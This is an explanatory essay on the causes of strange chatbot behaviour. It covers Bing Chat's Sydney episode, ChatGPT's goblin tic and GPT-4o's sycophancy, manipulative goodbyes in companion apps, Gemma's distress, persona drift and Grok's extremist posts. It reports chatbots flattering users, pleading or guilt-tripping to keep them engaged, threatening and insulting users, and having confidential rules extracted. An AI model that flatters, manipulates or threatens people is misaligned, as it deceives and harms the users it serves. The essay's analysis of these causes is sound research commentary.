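Descriptions of real chatbots also end up on the web. Bing Chat's behaviour in February 2023, when it called itself Sydney, prompted many articles and posts, and companies could have trained later models on them. If the self-fulfilling explanation is right, those models might have learned that chatbots behave like Sydney.

The journalist Kevin Roose, whose conversation with Sydney was among the most widely reported, believes something more personal happened. In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), he wrote that readers had for months sent him screenshots in which chatbots seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. In one case, included in an excerpt published by Longreads, a user asked a version of Llama 3, a Meta model released more than a year after the Sydney episode, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these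 days?" The model produced several paragraphs of complaint, ending with "I hate Kevin Roose."

In a passage reposted by the forum user conciselyverbose, Roose gave his theory that AI companies had scraped stories about him and Sydney from the web, and that their models had learned to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot and saw him as a threat. He said that conversations with AI researchers, some of whom had worked on Bing, supported this theory. Mark Riedl, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told him that text a model memorises from the internet becomes "memorialized in the language model". That makes it plausible that later models contained information about the episode, but this information would not necessarily make them behave like Sydney.

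The web developer Bjarnason suggests a simpler explanation, that people online often say they hate Kevin Roose and the model repeated them. Both explanations trace the hostility to the web, but only Roose's depends on the model treating stories about another AI as a guide to its own attitudes. Bjarnason gives no count of online opinions about Roose, and the Llama reply fits both explanations.

The evidence has other weaknesses. "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" implies that the model has feelings about him and that they have a history. Readers are also more likely to send a journalist a hostile reply than a dull one, so the screenshots can't show how common hostility was. A chatbot with web search on might have found articles about Sydney while answering, even if none were in its training data. A better test would be to ask the same question many times, with search off, about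 Roose and about technology reporters with no connection to Sydney. Researchers could also compare models trained before and after February 2023 and, where the training corpus is open, retrain a model without the Sydney stories.

A specific reaction to Roose's name is more plausible than a general shift towards Sydney's manner. If the episode produced 20,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, which is a generous estimate, they would total 20 million tokens, or 0.004% of a 500-billion-token corpus. Tice and colleagues added 250 times as much text about badly behaved AIs during pretraining and saw only a modest effect, which didn't carry over to new scenarios. But Roose's name is rare enough that articles about Sydney could make up much of the training text that mentions both him and chatbots. A few thousand articles might be enough to affect replies that mention him without changing other conversations.

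The episode could also have influenced later chatbots through the people who built them. A year after his conversation with Sydney, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint he heard about AI chatbots was that they were too boring. He raised the possibility that the backlash had helped make them so. If companies responded to the bad publicity by training their models to be more restrained, Sydney shaped its successors through post-training, and in the opposite direction from the one the self-fulfilling explanation predicts.

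## Causes outside the web corpus: rewards, prompts and long conversations

Developers have traced some odd chatbot habits to causes other than pretraining text. ChatGPT's goblin metaphors are probably the best-documented case, because OpenAI could examine the rewards and fine-tuning data as well as the replies to users, which are normally all that outsiders see.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly over-familiar. The company checked the model's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look especially alarming at the time.

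GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures more often still, and this time the team compared the personality settings that users could choose. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response, compared with all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high.

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a "broad internet trend", which should have affected all the settings more evenly. That rules out the simplest web explanation, but not every version. The Nerdy system prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful" mentor, and people who write that way online may well mention goblins more than others do. A model could have mentioned them more often under that prompt even if no reward had encouraged it.

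OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have responded to the words themselves. Either way, training on it would make mentions of goblins more common. OpenAI doesn't say how large the score difference was, and it doesn't report training a model without the reward.

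OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased in other conversations. It found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a much lower level without it. The same network produces both kinds of reply, so a habit learned under one prompt can carry over to others.

The habit could then pass from one model to the next through fine-tuning data. Developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, and its own answers may become examples in turn. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most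 mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Later events help separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less. Based on the published shares, moving Nerdy users to other settings would cut mentions by about two-thirds, even with no change to the model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't explain that rise, but goblins in the fine-tuning data could.

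OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction as forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question.

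### How user approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic

Another reward had more serious effects on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update completed on 25 April led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

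OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how a small change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

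honest: 0.8 − 0.4w  
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4w.

The honest reply earns the higher reward as long as the weight w is below 0.375. A developer could raise w from 0.1 to 0.3 and still reward honesty, but raising it to 0.4 would reward flattery.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added "fresher data", and the company published no results from tests that removed one change at a time. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

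OpenAI describes updates like this one as new post-training, and returning to the earlier version restored more balanced replies. If both versions came from the same base model, what that model had learned from the web can't explain the difference between them. The role of the fresher data is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't say what it contained or at which stage it was added.

OpenAI's checks failed to stop the update partly because one of them measured user approval, which had also been one of the training rewards. The company tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on that test. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive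 can have unintended side effects.

### Why companion apps ask users to stay

A company whose companion app earns money from engagement could have a reason to reward pleading. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that such companies have an incentive to make the companion seem to need care, because people want to look after something in distress. This incentive makes deliberate design plausible, but it doesn't show which part of the system produced a particular goodbye.

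At least one companion chatbot company has selected replies for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system on the Chai platform that learned from user interactions to score how engaging replies were. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

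Selecting replies in this way can change a chatbot's manner without changing the underlying model. Suppose the model pleads in a fraction p of its candidate replies, and pleading always gets the highest score. If the system picks the best of N candidates, the user sees a plea with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 5%, that gives 19% for four candidates and 56% for sixteen. The corpus could therefore supply a rare kind of reply that the reward makes common. Yet in the later audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them. The company may have changed its system in the meantime, but the result is a reason not to assume that rewards for engagement lead to pleading.

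The same researchers tested whether such goodbyes work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person one of six responses. The table shows the effect of each response and how often the tactic appeared among the manipulative replies in the app audit.

| Response to the goodbye | Share in the audit | Further messages, average | Further seconds, average |
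|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea such as "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

The two most common tactics in the apps were the least effective. If the companies had trained their chatbots only to keep people talking after a goodbye, hints of a secret should have been far more common than pleas. Pleading also seems bad for business in the longer term. When another group of participants read one of these exchanges, the plea raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale.

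The mismatch suggests many of these lines come from the character the model is playing. A devoted partner in a story might plead or grab someone's arm, whether or not that keeps a reader online. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and a plea might work better on someone who has used it for a year. The companies may also reward their models for something other than the messages users send after saying goodbye.

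Character descriptions could also account for some of the differences between apps. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises characters created by its users. A character may therefore sound jealous because a user described it that way.

The clearest sign of deliberate design is a pop-up that doesn't require a language model. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how Character.AI shows it to people who start deleting their account. The message includes the words "you sure about this?" and, according to the paper, uses guilt to keep them from leaving. Since the pop-up is part of the interface, someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it.

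Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. When another participant told his companion he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He was using ChatGPT, not a dedicated companion app, so a general assistant can apparently start to sound needy once a user has established a romance with it.

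Chen and Hiniker attribute the companions' behaviour to commercial design. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote and how users felt about it, but it doesn't show how the companies trained or prompted the companions. In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a user tried to leave. The companion was user-made and modelled on a book character with a mental illness. Its description and the model's general knowledge of troubled fictional lovers could be enough to explain the threat, although the company still chose to offer the character.

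A fair test would be to give one model the same character descriptions and compare its goodbyes with and without a reward for engagement. No company appears to have published such a test. On the available evidence, the character and the relationship seem to explain the wording of the pleas better than engagement rewards do, though rewards may still affect how often users see them.

### What base models can rule out

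For models with downloadable weights, researchers can compare the base model with the finished assistant. The base model already reflects the corpus, so if pretraining text made one company's chatbot unusually prone to distress, its base model should be too.

Soligo and colleagues used this reasoning when they compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, and their results pointed to post-training as the source of Gemma's distress. In their puzzle tests, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma showed strong distress in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations, while every model tested outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so in under 1%. They couldn't repeat those tests on base models, since a base model might appear calm only because it had started writing an unrelated document.

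They therefore had every model continue the openings of 20 distressed Gemma replies, half to number puzzles and half to ordinary questions. They took two openings from each puzzle reply, one ending after 20 tokens, when the tone was still neutral, and one ending where emotional language first appeared. For the ordinary questions they used only the second kind. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every opening.

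When given the emotional openings to ordinary questions, OLMo's base model continued with strong frustration 14% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Yet OLMo's finished assistant was among the calmest, a reversal that is hard to explain by differences between the corpora.

The comparison can't show which part of Google's post-training was responsible, because Google hasn't released the details or the intermediate models. The researchers also had to use the older 2.5 generation of Qwen in this part of the study. Gemma's corpus may also have left the base model with a tendency that appears only after post-training. Testing that would require giving all three base models identical post-training and seeing whether the difference returned.

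*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) measures how little training brings out the same tendency. The researchers trained the finished models on 450 examples of distressed replies, using an adapter and limiting how much of it could change. Gemma became as distressed with 15% to 25% of the adapter as with all of it, while Qwen and OLMo couldn't reach their own full levels with 25% or less. Distress is evidently easier to bring out in Gemma, but because the experiment used finished assistants, the tendency could have originated in either pretraining or later training.

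### Mirrored tone and repetition

A conversation can also change a chatbot's tone without changing its weights. In tone mirroring, for example, the reply matches the mood or style of the user's message. If angry posts in the pretraining corpus usually receive angry answers, an angry message makes an angry reply more probable. Preference training can strengthen this tendency if annotators prefer replies that match their mood, or weaken it if they prefer calm ones.

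Some chatbots also mirror the facts of a user's life. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, often told his companion chatbot that his family didn't understand him. The chatbot, which had no family, replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism too. He found this comforting.

Mirroring can't fully explain Gemma's distress, because in most tests the user's messages were unemotional rejections like "No, that's not right". The rejections did contribute to the distress, however. When Soligo and colleagues replaced them with neutral messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", the average frustration score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7 out of 10 throughout the conversation.

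Gemma's own earlier replies also contributed much of the frustration. They are part of the context for its next answer, so one despairing reply makes another more likely. To measure this effect, the researchers kept the user's rejections but replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a note saying they had been omitted. By the fifth turn, about 14% of its answers showed strong frustration, compared with about 80% when the replies were left in.

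The test probably overstates the effect of emotional language alone, because removing the replies also removed the record of Gemma's failed attempts. Replacing the replies with calm accounts of the same failures would separate the two effects. The chat format made little difference. When the researchers put the whole conversation into one long user message, 77% of answers still showed strong frustration by the eighth turn.

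Word-for-word repetition follows a similar pattern. If a model has written the same sentence ten times, the text now looks like a document in which that sentence keeps recurring, and an eleventh copy is a reasonable prediction. Suppose the chance of another copy is always q. The average number of further copies is then

q / (1 − q).

If a chatbot has a 50% chance of repeating a sentence after each copy, it will produce one more copy on average. At 98.8%, it will produce more than 80, about as many as in the Gemini reply that repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

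Context can also reduce the frustration a model expresses. Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to the prompts, for example by telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and didn't take difficult puzzles personally. In three-turn conversations, this cut its average frustration score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still showed strong frustration.

A distressed context can bring back a tone that training has mostly removed. After further training had almost eliminated Gemma's outbursts, the researchers asked the new version to continue replies that were already extremely distressed. Its continuations were still strongly frustrated 38% of the time.

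### Drift from the assistant persona

Long conversations can also weaken the assistant persona itself. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues measured this in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations as it answered 240 questions in each role. They also recorded its activations when it answered as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the normal self minus the average for the roles, the same calculation as for a persona vector.

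A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual assistant state. Roles such as evaluator and consultant fall near the assistant end, while bard and ghost fall near the other. The researchers also steered the models along the axis. When told that it was an economist, Qwen said it was a language model from Alibaba. When they also steered it away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

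To study drift, the researchers had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chatbots stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with code or writing. They drifted far more in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Messages in which users disclosed emotional vulnerability tended to cause drift, as did demands that the chatbot describe its inner experience.

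Drift seems to depend more on the latest message than on a steady build-up over the conversation. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Ordinary requests could bring a model back to its normal range. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information and returned to that range after a series of practical questions. But the latest message depends on what came before, so a long conversation can still lead a user to write the sort of message that causes drift.

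Some of the transcripts resemble conversations on the companion apps, although the models had no system prompt. When a simulated user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever". Llama told another, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before". These examples show that a general assistant can take on the role of devoted companion without a company instructing it to. The researchers chose them as case studies, so they don't show how often this happens.

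Moving away from the assistant persona isn't always harmful. The axis measures how far a model has moved from that persona, but gives less information about which character it has moved towards. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen was more likely to answer harmful questions after playing a demon than after playing an angel. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was moderate, from 0.39 to 0.52.

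Lu and colleagues' remedy is activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. At each chosen layer they replace the activation h with

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If the minimum is 10, the formula leaves an activation at 13 unchanged and raises one at 4 to 10 by adding 6 units in the assistant direction. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes the activation only when it falls below the minimum.

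The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data and applied it to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get round a model's safeguards, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the companion-like conversations with capping on, the models still offered support but encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

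The 60% figure concerns deliberate attempts to obtain harmful answers, while the evidence about neediness comes from a few replayed conversations with simulated users. The minimum may also need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English for Qwen 3 32B don't transfer to other languages. A minimum that suits English could therefore trigger a correction when a model is behaving normally in another language, or fail to trigger one when it has drifted.

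### When corpus and context act together

Context can only bring out behaviour a model can produce, and much of that ability comes from pretraining. Lu and colleagues found signs of this when they steered two base models with axes taken from their post-trained versions. Steering towards the assistant end made the base models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant persona therefore seems to build on human characters that were present before post-training.

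In April 2024, a member of a private Facebook group for New York parents asked about schools for children who are both gifted and disabled, and Meta's assistant replied that it had such a child. When members challenged it, it said that it was a language model and had no children. At the time, the assistant could join a group discussion if a question had gone unanswered for an hour.

Training data and context both seem necessary to explain why Meta's chatbot claimed to be a parent. In a parents' group, the most likely person to answer a question about schools is another parent, who will often begin with their own child. The model could have learned this pattern from any number of online discussions. But it would probably not have claimed to be a parent if asked the same question in an ordinary chat window, where Meta did not have it answer as if it were another member of the group. Nobody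 has published a test of this explanation, though it would be easy to ask the same question many times in both settings.

The Grok episode of July 2025 involved a more explicit instruction. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later and blamed a faulty update, active for 16 hours, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. The update had restored old instructions not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow extremist posts in a thread instead of answering responsibly.

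Here the model mirrored tone because its prompt told it to. xAI said it had identified the lines by experimentally removing parts of the prompt, which is the right kind of test for whether a prompt caused a behaviour. It didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't check how much each line mattered. Even if the explanation is correct, it covers only what triggered the posts. The model must have learned how extremists write from somewhere, and the corpus is the obvious source.

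If both the instructions and the learned material were necessary, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the posts each one caused.

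## Bing Chat in February 2023: five explanations compared

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its Bing search engine, in February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it insulted, threatened or courted them. There are at least five explanations for this behaviour, and several could be true together. People often cite the episode as proof of one of them, that chatbots pick up bad manners from the web. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, which supplied the model, has published the experiments that would show which are right, so the evidence consists of transcripts, company statements and later recollections.

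### What happened

Microsoft had tested a chat feature under the codename Sydney long before the preview. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that tests on "earlier models" began in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not verify the replies.

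Similar reports followed the February launch. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes a user who asked where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing Chat insisted that it was still 2022 and the film wasn't out yet, then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing.

Marvin von Hagen, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential rules on Twitter. On 14 February he posted its response to him, reproduced in Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter about the technology business. The chatbot called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." That week, it also told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It claimed that he was unhappily married.

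In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft acknowledged that long sessions could produce replies outside the "designed tone". It also reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. On 17 February the company limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. When it announced the limits, it said that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

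None of this shows how often the chatbot misbehaved, because users had little reason to share ordinary replies. Thompson tried to reproduce the viral conversations by copying their prompts, but this never seemed to work.

### Who blames what

Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University thought the chatbot was imitating online conversations. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, also pointed to training on web text. Graham's and Walsh's explanations differed from that of Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, who suspected that Microsoft had fine-tuned the model in a hurry and skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Microsoft blamed long sessions and the chatbot's mirroring of users' tone. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Microsoft business unit that included Bing, later said his team had deliberately shaped the personality of the chatbot, code-named Sydney.

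| Explanation | Who holds it | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of online conversation | Neubig, and Walsh in part | Chatbots trained on similar web text share the manner | ChatGPT rarely behaved this way |
| Hurried fine-tuning without RLHF | Branwen | Repetition, and odd replies that lead to odder ones | Both occurred, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed that it skipped RLHF |
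| Deliberate personality shaping | Parakhin | A similar manner on different base models, even in short chats | Parakhin recalls complaints about an earlier model |
| Long sessions and mirrored tone | Microsoft | Calm short chats, and hostility towards hostile users | Fits some long arguments, but not the declaration of love |
| Search results about itself | Branwen, as a contributing cause | More trouble after press coverage, especially when the chatbot searches | Fits the threats to von Hagen, but searching often restored the ordinary manner |

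### Imitation of online conversation

According to The Star, Neubig expected a conversation that had turned angry to stay angry, because the model had seen that pattern online. He explained the chatbot's "I love you" the same way. Laurent Daudet, co-founder of the French AI company LightOn, guessed more specifically that the exchanges in the training data had turned aggressive or inconsistent. Both men were commenting from outside Microsoft and OpenAI, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training mixture.

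Walsh writes in *Gaslighting, love bombing and narcissism* that a chatbot's training text could include all of Reddit and a large part of social media. He presents this as a general problem with chatbots, but for Sydney he theorises that Microsoft had used the unreleased GPT-4, which would be more capable than its predecessor and so better at making things up. He was right about the model, but greater capability doesn't explain why a chatbot would threaten a student.

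Accounts from people who used GPT-4 before OpenAI finished training it provide some support for the imitation explanation. Dave Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, told The Atlantic that the model tended to be "a bit of a mirror". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said it could suggest manipulative tactics to a user who wanted to persuade someone to date them. The magazine compared this advice to the lore of pick-up artist forums. But the comparison does not trace the advice to any text, and giving manipulative dating advice is different from courting the user.

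The main problem with imitation as a complete explanation is that ChatGPT did not commonly make threats or declare love, although OpenAI presumably trained its model on much the same kind of web text. Web text may have been necessary for Sydney's manner, but something else must have made that manner more likely in Bing Chat, or failed to suppress it.

The programmer Simon Willison suggested that the chatbot's mixture of threats and affection might have come from a clash between what it had learned from human exchanges and an instruction to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". That instruction was among the rules users had extracted from the chatbot, but it is unclear how much of the real system prompt they had obtained. Parakhin said on Twitter that the real one would also contain sample exchanges, while one user reported extracting the same rules many times.

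Thompson offered a version of the imitation theory that resembles the persona selection model. He had read a Twitter thread by janus, who wrote "Simulators", arguing that Sydney's manner was one of several characters a model could settle into. Thompson thought the model was imitating a particular kind of person found on the internet, someone who achieves a great deal, gets little appreciation and constantly feels disrespected. This would explain how one character could threaten, sulk and plead, but not why Bing Chat settled on that character and ChatGPT did not.

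### Fine-tuning in a hurry

In February 2023 Branwen proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model and that Microsoft had left out the training that made ChatGPT so restrained. He suggested that Microsoft had fine-tuned Sydney on sample conversations and perhaps on old collections of chatbot dialogue.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its own could produce the pattern he described. It teaches a model to continue good dialogues, but not to recover from its own mistakes. If the model writes one strange reply, the conversation no longer resembles the training examples, and the next reply may be stranger still. RLHF trains the model on its own answers, so it has more chance to learn to recover.

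Branwen based part of his case on the schedule. ChatGPT came out only about two and a half months before the new Bing, and its success had surprised both OpenAI and Microsoft. Branwen thought there was too little time to build an RLHF system, even counting from the previous summer, when Microsoft's chief executive first saw the new model. In his view, fine-tuning would have been the safer choice for engineers with a deadline.

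Branwen also compared Sydney's writing with ChatGPT's. Sydney sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and its behaviour grew worse during a conversation, whereas ChatGPT tended to return to its normal manner. Sydney would also attempt unrhymed poems, which ChatGPT generally wouldn't. Branwen recognised Sydney's habits from earlier base models.

Branwen also drew on statements by Microsoft staff. Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering, described working with OpenAI to fine-tune the model. She also described a system in which the model played a hostile user in thousands of simulated conversations and then labelled the results, but she did not mention RLHF. On 1 March, Parakhin announced new chat modes that used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Branwen thought this wording suggested RLHF was a recent addition. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI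 had warned Microsoft against releasing a version of GPT-4 without more training, because reducing bizarre responses would take time.

The evidence is suggestive, but each part can be read another way. Developers often use "fine-tuning" to include RLHF, so Bird's account doesn't rule out RLHF. Parakhin's remark could mean that Microsoft had used both kinds of model from the start. OpenAI's warning would also make sense if the model had received some RLHF but not enough.

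However, Charles Duhigg wrote in The New Yorker that Microsoft did use RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers choosing the better of two answers. His account doesn't make clear whether this happened before the February launch, and Branwen suspects it came afterwards. Branwen had earlier raised the possibility that the model had received RLHF and Microsoft's own fine-tuning had then undone it, though he knew of no case of anyone training a model in that order.

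Microsoft has confirmed much less than Branwen proposed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that Bing had been using it, as GeekWire reported. The company's post, also quoted by Fortune (2023), called the model in the preview "an early version". Branwen then described his theory of a GPT-4 without RLHF as confirmed, but Microsoft had confirmed only which model Bing used. His correct guess about GPT-4 is a reason to take his other reasoning seriously, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft skipped RLHF.

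If Microsoft did skip RLHF, that would explain why Sydney's manner wasn't restrained, but not where it came from. Branwen's account allows for it to have come from the base model, which could already imitate all sorts of people online, from the dialogues used for fine-tuning, or both. He associated Sydney's emoji and its teenage style of manipulation with chatbot datasets. If he is right, Sydney may have learned these traits from conversations collected for training chatbots rather than from ordinary web pages. This remains a guess, because nobody outside the company has identified the fine-tuning dialogues.

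### A personality "a little bit on edge"

In April 2026 Parakhin, by then chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify, gave an account that makes Sydney seem much less of an accident. He said in an interview for Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition* that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping Sydney's personality. He had learned the value of this at the Russian company Yandex, where he worked on a digital assistant called Alice. The team had found that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in.

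Parakhin ran the product, so his account carries more weight than an outsider's theory. It is also consistent with the extracted rule that Sydney should be entertaining and engaging. In 2023 he wrote that his team could make Bing either very interesting and creative or very factual, but found it extremely hard to do both. The team evidently discussed and adjusted the chatbot's manner.

However, his earlier statements suggest that the team didn't expect what happened. In February 2023 he called the problem a genuine surprise and said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any negative feedback of this type. When Microsoft had the model attack itself to find weaknesses, he found it less inventive than real users and "very nice by default". He had a reason to make the episode sound accidental in 2023 and to make a famous character sound deliberate three years later.

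Both accounts could be true if the team meant the chatbot to have some edge but didn't foresee how far it would go. Under the persona selection model, training a chatbot to be witty and stand its ground would make witty characters more likely, but also combative and resentful ones. A long argument could then bring out the hostile side of a character that was charming in short conversations.

Parakhin also doesn't say how the team shaped Sydney's personality. If they relied mainly on the system prompt, removing it should have removed the edge. If they wrote example dialogues, fine-tuning would have made the edge part of the model. His explanation would then overlap with Branwen's, because the same dialogues could have given Sydney its personality but not the restraint that RLHF provides.

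A random sample of ordinary chats would help test Parakhin's account. If the edge was deliberate, it should appear mildly in conversations of two or three turns about holidays or recipes. Parakhin said in 2023 that most people used the chatbot for only one to three turns, so Microsoft had plenty of suitable data. It never published a random sample of these chats.

### Long sessions and mirrored tone

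In its post about the first week, Microsoft attributed the behaviour to the conversation rather than the training. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also said that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, but that this took a lot of prompting and most users wouldn't encounter it.

Parakhin wrote on Twitter that the model could lose track of who had said what, so that after several rude messages it would predict the user's next message instead of replying. The chatbot's insults would then be a continuation of the user's own. This failure is more specific than the general drift and repetition seen in other chatbots, and it would account for some of the arguments.

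The link with session length is less informative than it seems, because a longer session also gives the chatbot more chances to misbehave. Suppose that each reply has the same probability p of being hostile, however long the conversation has lasted. The probability of at least one hostile reply in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If every turn had the same independent 1% chance of producing a hostile reply, the chance of at least one would be 5% in a session of 5 turns, 14% in 15 turns and 26% in 30 turns. Long sessions would therefore produce far more incidents each, even if their length did not confuse the model. To show that length was a cause, Microsoft would have to publish the rate of hostile replies at each turn, which it has not done.

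Mirroring doesn't explain all of the well-known cases either. Roose had not declared his love for the chatbot before it declared its love for him. Thompson was provocative but hardly abusive when he called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise. Sydney replied that he was not a good person and that it would block him and report him to its developers. A user's tone can encourage hostility without supplying the specific grievance or the threat to report Thompson.

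The cap on turns was a sensible precaution, but later events make it a poor test of whether long sessions caused the behaviour. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports that Microsoft raised the limit in steps. If length had been the main cause, the behaviour should have returned at 15 turns, when sessions could again reach the length at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. But Microsoft was also changing the models and prompts during these weeks, so a calmer chatbot at 15 turns would not show which change had worked.

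### Search results about itself

Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing Chat could also search the live web while answering. Once newspapers and Twitter users described Sydney, the chatbot could retrieve those descriptions and continue in the same manner. Branwen thought this might create a feedback loop, in which the strangest conversations attracted the most attention and then became the easiest to find. He later said Bing was retrieving his comments about it. Articles about Sydney may also have influenced later models by entering their training data.

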